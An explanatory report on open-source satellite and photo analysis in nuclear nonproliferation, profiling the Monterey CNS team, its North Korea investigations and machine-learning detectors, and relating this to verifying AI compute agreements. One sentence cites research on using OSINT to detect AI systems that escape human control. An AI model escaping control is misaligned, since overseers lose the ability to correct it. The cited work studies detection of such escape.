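# Open-source intelligence and data-science teams in nuclear nonproliferation research, and what they contributed to AI governance

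## Open-source nuclear monitoring, data science and AI governance

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to more states or groups. Governments lead it, and for nuclear material they rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose safeguards (inspections, reports and analysis) check that states do not divert the material to weapons. Research centers at universities, think tanks and non-profit groups study treaties and train future officials and analysts. Since about 2000, a growing number of them have also monitored weapons programs themselves through open-source intelligence (OSINT), which uses only material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, trade records, photographs and official statements. In the 2010s some centers recruited people who could write code and work with machine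 learning, and by the 2020s a few of their analysts and institutions were publishing on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

Outside analysts can gather evidence, but they cannot settle whether a state has broken a treaty. In *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues call gathering evidence "monitoring" and reserve "verification" for the policy judgment, which belongs to the states that signed the treaty. Writers on AI mostly use "verification" more broadly, for any use of evidence to check whether a party is keeping a commitment. The broader sense is more useful for comparing the two fields.

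### The end of a near-monopoly

From 1960 until about 2000, only a handful of governments had detailed pictures of other countries from orbit. CORONA, a CIA and US Air Force satellite project, failed on its first 13 missions. According to Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy*, the fourteenth photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy-plane flights combined, and its film parachuted down to be caught in midair over the Pacific.

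The uses of such pictures depend largely on their resolution, the area of ground that one pixel covers. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) traces how the resolution available to civilian buyers improved. The US Landsat program offered 80-meter pictures from 1972, too coarse for most monitoring. The French SPOT-1 satellite reached 10 meters in 1986, in time to observe the Chernobyl disaster. In early 2000, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite producing optical pictures finer than two meters. By 2015 nearly 30 did, and the sharpest pictures, at 31 centimeters, were detailed enough to tell a sedan from a station wagon. Prices also fell. An archived frame had once cost $3,000 to $4,000, but by 2015 about $350 bought 25 square kilometers, and a phone app sold single square kilometers for $10. Google Earth offered many pictures for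 free. Researchers who tried to predict these changes in 1990 correctly expected untrained people to misread images, but they did not expect commercial resolution to go below one meter, and they thought cost would exclude nearly everyone.

The IAEA set up its own imagery unit in 2001. By 2019, Defense One counted 17 major groups or players outside the agency tracking illicit nuclear activity, among them the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, and a coin dealer in Tennessee who maps North Korea in the evenings. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the hope behind such work to the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1946 wanted citizens to help police a nuclear treaty. The paper also describes the work as biased, because most of these groups are in the United States and Western Europe and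 tend to look at countries their own governments already worry about. A lack of findings about some other country may only mean that nobody looked.

Access to satellite images can still be restricted. David (2026), in *The future of Earth observation*, describes observation from orbit as increasingly private, but private firms have governments as clients. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, a New York Times opinion piece by Ballinger and Toombs (2026), describes a blackout of high-quality images of the Middle East for much of 2026. Ballinger, an open-source researcher, blames pressure from the US government, the companies' biggest customer. One of those companies, Planet Labs, restored its Middle East imagery in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Outside monitors who depend on commercial images, including images of reactors, risk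 losing access in the same way.

### How an analyst reads an image

Most nonproliferation groups work with electro-optical satellite imagery, which is made from reflected sunlight and looks like photographs taken from above. It can't show the ground through cloud or in darkness. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can, because the satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echo. ASF's *SAR*, an introduction from an Alaskan radar archive, stresses that the technique works at night and through cloud and rain. Radar images take practice to read, because metal fences and roof edges appear bright while the sides of buildings that face away from the beam appear black.

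*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) gives four steps for analyzing satellite imagery and applies them to China's CFR-600 site, which has two fast breeder reactors. The site is of interest because such reactors produce more plutonium than they consume.

The analyst first works out what a plant like this should look like. Liquid sodium, not water, cools the CFR-600, so there should be no open cooling ponds around the reactor. There should be equipment for argon, the gas that keeps sodium away from air and moisture. The reactor building should be near the middle of the site, perhaps 40 to 50 meters long, and probably have a dome. Most of this information comes from company announcements, technical papers and photographs taken on the ground, which the analyst studies before looking at satellite images.

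The next step was to collect images. Krawec wanted cloud-free color images at half-meter resolution from two periods: late 2022, when the second reactor building was still open and under construction, and the spring or summer of 2025. Analysts with small budgets often start with free, low-resolution images and buy a high-resolution one only after something on the ground has changed, a practice known as tipping and cueing.

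In the analysis, each visible feature matches the expectations from the first step. At the CFR-600, a curved shadow reveals a domed roof, and an image from September 2022 shows the outline of the reactor vessel inside the unfinished building. Krawec says only that four thin stacks with metal tops "could be" argon towers. No steam plume is visible, but this does not mean that the reactor is idle, because a sodium-cooled plant would be unlikely to vent visible vapor.

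The remaining evidence is that water was flowing from the site back into the sea in May 2025 and the security perimeter looked finished. Krawec infers from this that at least one reactor was running. Steam is the main evidence at a different Chinese site, a plant in Gansu province for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, takes periodic steam since January 2026 as the sign that the plant has likely started up. Whether steam matters depends on the plant's design, so analysts do the background reading first. Jeffrey Lewis, who leads imagery work at the Monterey center, says in SPIE's *Satellite warriors* that most of the job is inference, a search for patterns and departures from them.

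Images from different sensors can corroborate one another. In September 2014, a thermal image of North Korea's uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with pixels 100 meters wide, showed a warm spot at one corner. Sharper optical images showed two banks of small cooling units there, and one taken in January 2014 showed white patches, apparently frozen vapor, beside both banks. Pabian argues that together the images suggest both banks were running by early 2014, which no single image would have shown.

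Mistakes are common enough to have changed how analysts work. Pabian lists a cotton mill in Syria that was mistaken for a possible centrifuge plant, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but was for a hotel. To guard against such errors, analysts use peer review and a fixed vocabulary in which "suspect" means low confidence, "possible" medium, and "probable" higher. Readers take a statement without one of these qualifiers as certain. A 2012 course outline from MIIS, the graduate school that houses the Monterey center, already included caveats and peer review.

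### Classifiers and labelled examples

Analysts cannot keep up with daily satellite images of the whole planet. One solution is a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories such as "missile site" and "not a missile site". Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. The model predicts a label for each example, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. After many rounds, the developers test the model on labelled examples they kept out of training, because a model can do very well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones.

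The usual output is a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which the model reports a find. A low cutoff catches more of the real sites and raises more false alarms. Two rates describe the trade:

- true positive rate = real sites found ÷ all real sites
- false positive rate = other places wrongly flagged ÷ all other places

Neither rate alone gives the chance that a flagged place actually contains the target. That chance also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among all the places searched. When targets are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber finds.

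This method suits nuclear subjects poorly in one respect, because the world has few enrichment plants or missile bases to learn from. Al-Sayed and colleagues write that trust suffers when relevant training data and good labels are scarce, when someone deliberately tampers with the data, and when nobody can explain a model's reasoning. Ulrich and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2019, writing that users have less confidence in a result when they do not understand the algorithm behind it.

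### Why some AI governance needs eyes on buildings

AI governance means the rules, institutions and technical checks meant to steer how AI is built and used. Satellites are no help with much of it. Enforcing a law on chatbots for children, or testing a model's safety before release, requires access to companies and their products. Physical sites matter when a rule concerns compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that compute is detectable in a way that data, algorithms and finished models are not. A large data center needs land, power and cooling, so it is harder to hide than software that can be carried across a border on a disk.

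States have so far agreed on little that would require such checks. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), a much weaker commitment than a limit on computing. Stronger commitments would raise the question of trust, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow the two countries to agree on more.

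In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to confirm both that declared uses of large-scale compute are what their owners claim and that nobody is running undeclared ones, for instance in hidden data centers. Satellite images help mainly with the hidden sites, and even there Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement. Their main layers of verification are security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips' networks, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

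Small data centers are also harder to identify from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can mostly pick out an unconcealed facility of 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) or more, because cooling towers look out of place on so small a building. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 megawatts the whole installation fits inside a 12-meter container. Their evidence includes a data center classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed four of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the threshold rests on this one analysis, and that an owner trying to conceal a facility might hide a much larger one. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI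 Development*, doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Analysts would also need permits, company records or other sources, much as they do for a reactor site.

### What could carry over, and what would show it

Cooling units helped to reveal activity at Yongbyon, and they are also the best outward sign of a data center. This similarity does not establish that the search for data centers grew out of nuclear work, since anyone who studies hot machinery from above will look at how it sheds heat. Published comparisons between arms control and AI do not establish it either. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the history of arms control, but a writer can do that without having worked in a nuclear center or used its techniques. A shared institution is also weak evidence, because two teams there may never exchange a dataset or a draft.

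Nuclear teams could have contributed to AI governance in four main ways, through people, methods, data and tools, or reputation. The most obvious is that an analyst takes up AI, whether or not they leave the nuclear team, and author lists and biographies record this. Krawec's biography, for example, names the IAEA, Google and AI policy, which documents a career across both fields but not which skills went into which piece of work. Methods can spread without their inventors, through training, citations or a visible procedure such as tipping and cueing. Data and tools include labelled images, trade databases, code and imagery subscriptions, and the evidence that they were shared is a file or program in use, or a credit to its maker. Reputation is harder to trace. A center known for sound nuclear work may find it easier to raise money for AI projects or to get officials to read the results,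 but only a statement from the funder or official would show that the center's name made the difference.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) study how OSINT might detect AI systems that escape human control. The paper draws on 14 interviews, including some with practitioners of OSINT for nonproliferation, according to the acknowledgements. This documents a transfer of expertise between the fields, but the interviewees are anonymous, so the expertise can't be traced to any particular center. The paper also has a section on where analogies with older intelligence work fail.

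A distinguished record in nuclear research does not establish that the resulting AI work is credible. At a minimum, the work needs a published method so that others can repeat it and find errors. It is more credible if it has also been checked against known facts, for example by running a classifier on sites whose identity is certain or comparing a satellite-based estimate with a ground inspection. Stating uncertainty also counts in an author's favor, as with Krawec's "could be" and the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten place on their own threshold.

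Use by others is a useful but unreliable sign of a study's quality. In 2011 a Georgetown University professor and a group of students suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than US intelligence had estimated. According to Defense One, the study was wrong, but it made national headlines, prompted congressional hearings and kept Pentagon staff busy rechecking their figures. Such attention is weak evidence of quality. Use by others is better evidence when specialists have tested a result, or have built on its data and found the data reliable.

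## The open-source team at the James Martin Center in Monterey

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) started with trade records, long before its staff worked with satellite images. William Potter, a specialist on the Soviet Union, founded it in 1989. He was researching the international nuclear trade at the time, and colleagues at the US national laboratories could not answer basic questions about it, according to *True Detectives*, a profile of the team in Middlebury College's magazine (Dorfman, 2018). Much of the missing information was in obscure trade publications. State Department officials liked Potter's proposal to collect it but thought it would cost too much, so he bought a $400 piece of software and hired three researchers and one programmer.

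Within a few years they were marketing the result, the Emerging Nuclear Suppliers Database, to the US government and the IAEA. They used it to identify components of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programs, sometimes before the United Nations or the US government had publicly done so. The center chose from the outset to use only open sources, which are also easier to share. Potter recalls in Blass's *Eyes on the prize* (2018), a trade journal's report on a visit to Monterey, that the Department of Energy would not share classified data even with the State Department, "but everyone could share ours".

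Analysts who had taught themselves to read satellite images brought them into the center's work. Melissa Hanham was an intern in Seoul with the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, when North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. At CNS she looked for missile sites on Google Earth because the center had no budget for commercial images, and on her first real try she found a missile on a launchpad near Musudan-ri. Hanham told Dorfman that almost everyone in the field is self-taught, except people who come from intelligence agencies.

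Jeffrey Lewis, now at Stanford University, directed the center's East Asia program and had worked with Hanham since 2011. He studied philosophy and political science as an undergraduate and earned a doctorate in policy studies. He started the blog Arms Control Wonk in 2004 in response to the weak intelligence behind the invasion of Iraq, according to *Ground Control*, a March 2017 profile in Monterey County Weekly. The team later published many of its methods on the blog, including guides to measuring a tower from its shadow and reading the hidden data in an image file.

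Students learned the work in class and then on current cases. Hanham taught a course called Open Source Analysis for Nonproliferation Studies, according to Arms Control Wonk's biography page, *Melissa Hanham*. David Schmerler, a student of Hanham and Lewis, spent evenings watching North Korean missile videos, joined the staff in 2015 and became the team's best-known 3D modeller. Arms Control Wonk's *Open-source intelligence*, the blog's index of method posts, credits a first-year student, Bo Kim, with work on 3D models of Iranian centrifuges. It also lists a 2018 post by Grace Liu on a failed Indian missile test that she found with Schmerler and another analyst, Michael Duitsman. Liu had come to the center as a graduate student fluent in Chinese and Korean, while also serving as a military intelligence officer in the National Guard. By 2025 Sam Lair, who had earned a master's degree at Monterey,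 was managing the team's investigations, according to FPRI (2025), a think tank in Philadelphia.

### How many were data scientists

Dorfman visited in February 2018 and published in May. The North Korea team then had fewer than ten experts, not counting graduate students. Dorfman names six CNS analysts: Lewis, Hanham, Schmerler, Catherine Dill, Joshua Pollack and Andrea Berger, a specialist in illicit finance. He doesn't describe any of them as a data scientist or programmer.

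The team was similar four years later. *North Korea's monster fake out* (2022), an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, describes six people who worked with Lewis. Lisa Levina spoke Korean and modelled rockets, Steven De La Fuente worked with satellite images and heat maps, and Tricia White found clues in social media. Duitsman was the expert on shadows, and John Ford had an exceptional visual memory. Only Ben Mueller, whose colleagues called him the "Walking Computer", came from a science and engineering background.

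Neither article lists the whole staff, so an exact split can't be worked out from them. None of the people named is documented as a data scientist, and the only documented programmer is the one Potter hired around 1989. The rest were mostly regional and policy specialists who had learned to use imagery and modelling software such as Google Earth, SketchUp and Blender, which takes skill but is different from writing software or training a classifier.

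The center did some data work. A CNS leaflet in Blass's article describes network analysis of links between weapons scientists, and searches of online marketplaces for goods with both civilian and military uses. An earlier flyer (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016) advertises a crowdsourcing platform for volunteers to analyze satellite images. Neither leaflet credits anyone with the code for these tools. The center also worked with the satellite company Planet and the data firm OmniSci on a machine-learning search for missile sites. If the core team had something of its own to offer AI governance, it was more likely skill in drawing inferences from images, and in teaching others to do so, than experience in machine learning.

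### From a propaganda video to a launch site

In March 2022 the team investigated a video of the Hwasong-17, a North Korean missile big enough to carry several nuclear warheads to the United States. North Korea announced a successful launch on March 24, and state television showed Kim Jong Un overseeing it. Lewis credits Colin Zwirko, a correspondent at the news service NK News, with being the first to say that something was wrong. NK Pro's *Imagery casts doubt over North Korea's Hwasong-17 ICBM claims* used satellite images to date the footage to March 16 or earlier, and Lewis's team set out to check.

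Duitsman first used shadows to check North Korea's account of an afternoon launch. Online tools can calculate the sun's position, and therefore the direction of shadows, from the place, date and time. In March, shadows in Korea point roughly west in the morning and roughly east in the afternoon. Duitsman compared the shadow directions expected at the two possible launch times with those in the video, which fitted a morning launch.

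The analysts then tried to locate the launch truck. A drone shot in the video showed it at an odd angle on a road, with enough surrounding detail to fix its exact position. They compared the shot with a high-resolution Planet image from March 16 and found the same buildings, fields and damage to the road surface. The truck was gone, but there was a dark smear where it had stood, with a half-rectangular edge that seemed to trace the truck's outline. Lewis interprets the smear as a burn scar from a launch eight days before the announced one. The analysts found no burn marks in images from March 24.

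They also compared the missile's acceleration with their own models. Wall (2022), in *Did North Korea lie about its big ICBM test launch?*, reports that the missile in the video gained speed more slowly than a Hwasong-17 should. The slow acceleration is harder to interpret than the burn scar, since it could come from a failing engine or from spliced footage of another missile.

Lewis concluded that North Korea launched the Hwasong-17 on March 16, that it exploded, and that the military launched a missile it trusted more on March 24. Wall suggests the second missile was possibly a Hwasong-15, which had flown successfully in 2017.

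Sources outside CNS support the result. NK Pro had already arrived at the earlier date, and *Analysts say images of 'monster' North Korean ICBM* (Smith, 2022), a Reuters report from the week of the launch, cites analysts who found that the shadows and weather did not fit the official account. The date and place of the filmed launch are therefore well supported. It is less certain what flew on March 24. Japanese authorities tracked a 71-minute flight that day, which reached an altitude of about 6,000 kilometers, but the satellite images only rule out that stretch of road as its starting point. Lewis calls the substitution "the simplest answer".

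### Measuring objects in photographs

A photograph has no scale, so the analyst needs something in it whose real size is known. In Arms Control Wonk's *3D Modeling as an Analytic Tool* (2016), Nate Taylor, then a graduate research assistant at CNS, used a launch truck to measure the Musudan, a North Korean missile with a range of about 3,500 kilometers. The principle is a simple proportion:

- missile length = real height of truck × (missile length in picture ÷ truck height in picture)

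The proportion holds only if the camera faces both objects squarely and the lens distorts the edges very little, so Taylor chose a photograph that came close to meeting both conditions. Taylor calculated that the missile was 11.5 meters long and 1.5 meters wide, then traced its outline into a 3D model. In the model, the warhead compartment measured about 850 millimeters across, wide enough for the sphere of roughly 600 millimeters that Kim had posed with.

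Taylor at first modelled the inside of the missile incorrectly, assuming that the fuel tanks sat flush against each other as they did in the Soviet missile the North Koreans had based theirs on. Lewis posted the model on Twitter, where a user pointed out that ribs on the missile's skin did not fit that layout, and Taylor changed it. Taylor warns that modellers can keep adjusting details until the picture looks the way they want.

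The team used photographs of Kim watching a crane lift a Hwasong-12 to estimate the missile's weight, as O'Brien describes in *To measure the prowess of North Korean missiles, researchers spy*, a PBS broadcast from February 2018. The analysts identified the crane's Japanese maker from a logo. They modelled the building, the missile and the crane in 3D to work out how far the arm reached and at what angle, then looked up how much that crane can lift in that position. This gives only an upper limit on the weight, because the crane may have been lifting less than its maximum. The missile was lighter than they had expected, which Lewis took as a sign of modern machine tools.

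With a weight, they could estimate the engine's power by timing the missile's rise from the pad. Just after liftoff,

- thrust ≈ mass × (upward acceleration + gravitational acceleration)

so an error in the mass produces a proportional error in the thrust. Lewis said the estimate matched a leaked US intelligence figure exactly. That is a good check on the method, since it compares the result with one that presumably drew on secret sources, but O'Brien gives neither number.

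The analysts also used a model to locate a building. A 13-second video from the early 2000s showed Kim Jong Il among missiles in a hall with unusual windows in its walls and roof. The analysts used the windows to model the inside, worked out what the outside must look like, and found the building in a satellite image.

In *The Clothes Geolocate the Man*, Lewis and Schmerler (2016) used a simpler comparison to locate a March 2016 photograph of Kim beside a mock-up of a nuclear warhead at an undisclosed site. Michael Madden, another North Korea watcher, had suggested the Thaesong machine plant near Pyongyang. Lewis and Schmerler found a four-second clip of the same room, with the same green banner and yellow beams, in which Kim wore different clothes. Those clothes matched the ones he wore on a visit that state media had openly placed at Thaesong. Satellite images also showed an extension to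 the plant's curved roof, built between 2012 and 2015, which was visible from inside the room. Lewis and Schmerler concede that matching clothes prove little without the other evidence.

Publishing such results can make the next investigation harder. Schmerler had also used objects in the room to measure the device, and Defense One reports that the next North Korean photograph of a warhead was taken in an otherwise empty room. It is not known whether his work was the reason.

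### How the findings held up

The team's best-known claim took years to confirm. In 2018 a group of experts that included Lewis identified a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as a uranium enrichment plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Facility*. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) accepted that North Korea probably had enrichment sites besides the known one at Yongbyon, but argued from satellite images that Kangson was not one of them.

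In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim among centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, without giving the location. Lair told NK Pro that the walls of one room lined up well with an annex built at Kangson that year (*North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*, 2024). Lewis called the annex's odd shape and its columns and beams a "strong match" (*Photos likely show undeclared North Korea uranium enrichment site, analysts say*, BusinessWorld). NK Pro's own analysts agreed, but Lewis was not a neutral judge of a claim he had helped to make. Better confirmation came in June 2025, when the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, treated Kangson as a known enrichment plant, telling the agency's board that a new building at Yongbyon had features "similar to the Kangson enrichment plant".

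Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, matched Grossi's description to a construction site they had been watching and measured its central hall at about 95 by 24 meters. They estimated its output by comparing it with the main hall at Kangson, which they think holds 3,936 centrifuges. At about 4 units of enrichment work per machine, Kangson's hall would provide 15,744 units a year, enough for about 73 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The new hall is about the same size, but North Korea has packed its more recent halls more tightly, so they give three scenarios of 73, 85 and 98 kilograms a year and call the tightest packing a worst case. These figures are much less certain than the location, because they depend on North Korean scientists' statements about the machines, which Lair and Lewis find consistent with customs data and photographs, and on a building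 that was still under construction in April 2025.

The team has also debunked claims. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group said that the company Matiran was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its Tehran office. Defense One reports that within a week Lewis's team had found no trace of construction in satellite images from the alleged period, and none of the ventilation or electrical equipment seen at known enrichment sites. A 3D model showed that the space was too small for the machinery. The group's photograph of a lead door, supposedly meant to block radiation, came from a commercial Iranian website. The analysts also tracked down a man who had visited the office, and he told them that the company regularly brought in foreign contractors.

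The team could not always confirm its findings. In March 2017 Schmerler combined two photographs of a monitor next to Kim and counted five missiles on the screen, although North Korea had announced four launches. Days later he and Lewis had still not formally released the finding, because they could not confirm it in satellite images. Lewis told Monterey County Weekly that he would "rather be occasionally second and never wrong", but the newspaper printed the theory.

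The team or sympathetic journalists chose these cases, and Dorfman was writing for the college's own magazine. The cases show that the methods can work, but not how often they fail.

### Who paid, and who supplied the images

Several organizations paid for parts of the center's technical work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, commissioned 3D models of missiles and a video library of nuclear and missile sites. The center wrote a study for the State Department on how the public could help check compliance with treaties. A Defense Department grant funded research on whether 3D printing could help weapons programs. Blass does not give the amounts or say who paid the North Korea team's salaries.

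The audience also included government. Robert Shaw, who ran the center's export control program, told Blass that the State and Defense Departments' interest in its North Korea research had risen sharply in 2017. Lewis and his colleagues briefed government analysts but still publicly disagreed with official and expert opinion, notably with American analysts who doubted that North Korean missiles could reach the US mainland.

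Lewis told Dorfman that CNS sometimes bought satellite images but more often persuaded companies to provide them. In February 2018 he had just returned from Germany with a promise of new images from Airbus. Planet supplied frequent pictures at about three meters per pixel, which the team used for tipping and cueing. In 2018, for example, a propaganda photograph showed Kim in front of a map that suggested a missile parts factory was about to expand. Planet's images showed when construction began, and the team then ordered close-ups.

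### The sale of the campus

CNS belongs to Middlebury College in Vermont, which merged with the graduate school in Monterey in 2010. In August 2025 the college's trustees voted to end the school's residential degree programs by June 2027. Middlebury's president, Baucom, called this a financial decision in *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*. Enrollment had dropped steeply after the pandemic, and a four-year recovery plan had missed its first targets. Monterey County Weekly reported that a faculty motion in May had put the school's cost to the college at more than $25 million a year.

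The trustees also voted to keep the research centers that cover their own costs. Middlebury has confirmed that CNS will continue as part of the college, with locations in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna.

In May 2026 Middlebury announced that it was negotiating exclusively to sell the campus to Soka University of America, a small university in Southern California. Soka University of America (2026) announced the acquisition on August 19, and Middlebury expected the sale to close in September. The deal covers the whole campus at an undisclosed price, according to Monterey County Weekly, but Middlebury will continue to run CNS there. Soka is keeping the master's program in nonproliferation and terrorism studies and plans to start classes in the fall of 2027.

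The center and the degree program that supplied it with students will then have different owners. Schmerler and Lair both joined the staff after studying at Monterey. When Middlebury and Soka announced the sale, neither said whether Soka's students will be able to work at CNS in the same way.

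## Machine learning in the search for missile and nuclear sites

Analysts at CNS had noticed that North Korea often hides missile production sites at the ends of new mountain roads. With Planet and OmniSci, they tried to use this pattern to search the whole country. OmniSci, whose database software let users explore very large maps interactively, described the project in an undated webcast announcement.

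The machine learning came from Planet, which had a new product showing month by month where roads had changed, at a resolution of 5 meters. At that scale a mountain road is only one or two pixels wide. The partners combined the road data with three measures of the terrain:

- elevation = height above sea level
- percent slope = 100 × (rise ÷ horizontal distance)
- topographic position = height of a place compared with the ground around it, which separates ridges from valley floors

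The partners put these inputs into a suitability model, which scores each place by how well it meets several conditions at once. Planners use such models to choose locations for wind farms, but the partners used one to guess where another government had already built sites.

The partners knew of fewer than 20 sites, so they kept a "human in the loop" rather than training a classifier to recognise the sites themselves. Analysts worked out, partly by hand, the road and terrain characteristics of the known sites, then searched the country for similar places. With so few examples, testing a classifier is as hard as training it. If developers train on 15 sites and keep five for the test, a detector that finds only 55% of real sites would still find all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect test result would be weak evidence.

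The search produced hundreds of candidates, which CNS planned to examine and then monitor. Most are probably something else, since mines, dams and ordinary army posts also sit at the ends of mountain roads. The method also favors sites that resemble the ones analysts already know, so a missile plant on flat land beside an old road would score low even if it looked suspicious from above.

### Rare targets and false alarms

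A few analysts can work through hundreds of candidate sites, but a fully automatic detector could produce far more. Suppose a country fills one million image tiles, 20 of which contain a hidden site, and the detector finds 95% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other tiles. It would flag 19 tiles correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

- hits = 20 × 0.95 = 19
- false alarms = 999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
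- share of flagged tiles that contain a site = 19 ÷ (19 + 10,000) ≈ 0.2%

Only about one in 500 of the detector's flags is right. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 53,000.

Narrowing the search is easier. If road and terrain data cut the million tiles to 10,000 without losing a site, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flag in six would be correct. But the detector cannot find a site that the filter has wrongly discarded.

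Even the unfiltered detector might be useful. One analyst can review only about 100 square kilometers of imagery a day, according to *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. If each tile in the example covers one square kilometer, an analyst would need 10,000 days to review every tile but only about 100 days to review the flagged ones. The detector would save about 99% of the labor, provided nobody treats flagged tiles as confirmed sites.

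Another approach needs no labelled sites. In the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018), Joshua Rutkowski, Morton Canty and Allan Nielsen apply a statistical test to free radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. The test flags a change in a pixel when its radar echoes differ over time by more than chance would readily explain, then restarts from that date to look for further changes. The resulting maps show when each pixel first changed, when it last changed and how often it changed.

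The base-rate problem also applies here. At a significance level of 0.01, which the three use as an example, about 1% of unchanged pixels will appear to have changed in any one test. Sentinel-1 pixels are 10 meters wide, so a 10-kilometer square of land contains a million of them, and chance alone would mark about 10,000 as changed. But construction tends to disturb neighboring pixels repeatedly, and the map of how often each pixel changed shows these clusters well, though an analyst still has to find out what is being built.

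### Inferring whether a reactor is running

Zoe Gastelum and Timothy Shead, of Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, worked on a problem with far more examples. In the same special issue, they asked whether a program could tell from a photograph that a known nuclear plant was operating. They wanted to help IAEA analysts, who cannot look through all the pictures people post online. They chose steam rising from a wide-based, narrow-waisted cooling tower as the sign that a plant was operating.

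Their data were ground-level photographs, not satellite images. They ran five searches on the photo-sharing site Flickr, with terms such as "nuclear power plant", and took the top 1,000 results from each. After removing duplicates, they labelled the remaining 4,460 pictures by hand. About 40% showed the outside of a cooling tower and 27% showed a steam plume.

Gastelum and Shead first checked whether the sign was reliable. Location data matched 236 pictures of cooling towers to 22 nuclear sites in the United States, and government records of daily outages showed whether each plant was running on the day the picture was taken. They counted a plant as operating if it was producing at least half of its capacity. The cutoff made little difference, because American reactors mostly run at nearly full power or not at all.

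Gastelum and Shead then trained convolutional neural networks, models whose early layers respond to edges and colors and whose later layers combine these into larger shapes. They trained more than 10,000 networks from scratch with different settings, but these did poorly, with accuracy ranging from 60% to 80%. They concluded that 4,460 pictures were too few and switched to transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model already trained on other data. They took VGG-16, a network trained on millions of labelled pictures of animals, food and everyday objects, kept most of its early layers fixed, and retrained the rest on pictures of cooling towers and steam.

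They tried two designs. One determined separately whether each picture showed a tower and whether it showed steam, and the other sorted each picture into one of four categories. On the full collection, the first design labelled 90.6% of pictures correctly and the second 85.5%. These figures measure only how well the network detected towers and steam. It was less successful in some respects at judging whether the plant was running, as the results for the 236 American pictures show. Precision is the share of a method's calls that were right, and recall is the share of the real cases that it found.

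| Method | "Operating": precision | "Operating": recall | "Not operating": precision | "Not operating": recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People looking for tower and steam | 96% | 95% | 89% | 91% |
| Network with two yes-or-no outputs | 95% | 83% | 66% | 87% |
| Network with four categories | 94% | 87% | 71% | 86% |

Both networks were almost always right when they classified a plant as "operating", but about a third of their "not operating" classifications were wrong. The latter error is more worrying for an inspector, because a reactor that a state has declared shut but is secretly running could pass as idle. These figures may also overstate the networks' accuracy, since the 236 pictures came from the same collection as the training images, and Gastelum and Shead do not state whether they excluded these pictures from training.

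The high precision also depends on the sample, in which most of the plants were running. The first network correctly identified 83% of running plants and wrongly labelled 13% of idle ones "operating". At those rates, if only one picture in 100 came from a running plant, just 6% of the pictures labelled "operating" would be correct. The method is therefore better suited to checking declared power stations than to searching for secret ones.

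Gastelum and Shead acknowledge other limits. Coal plants have the same cooling towers, and one American nuclear station stands next to a coal plant with three of them. Flickr appeals to serious photographers, so many of the pictures were artistic and digitally altered. The network's confidence scores are not probabilities, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. The sign also does not work at plants without visible steam, probably including China's CFR-600.

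### Artificial pictures of nuclear plants

Transfer learning reduces the number of real examples a developer needs. Developers can also make artificial examples when real ones are scarce. Gastelum and other researchers at Sandia used a game engine, the software that draws scenes in video games, to produce pictures of uranium hexafluoride containers against various backgrounds for image-recognition models.

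In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues in Berlin and at Princeton University similarly created synthetic satellite images of whole nuclear power plants. They say they did so because real high-resolution images are very expensive for anyone who needs them daily, and because there are too few relevant facilities to support broad conclusions. They intended the synthetic images for a tabletop exercise, in which participants work through an imagined monitoring problem, and did not train a detector on them.

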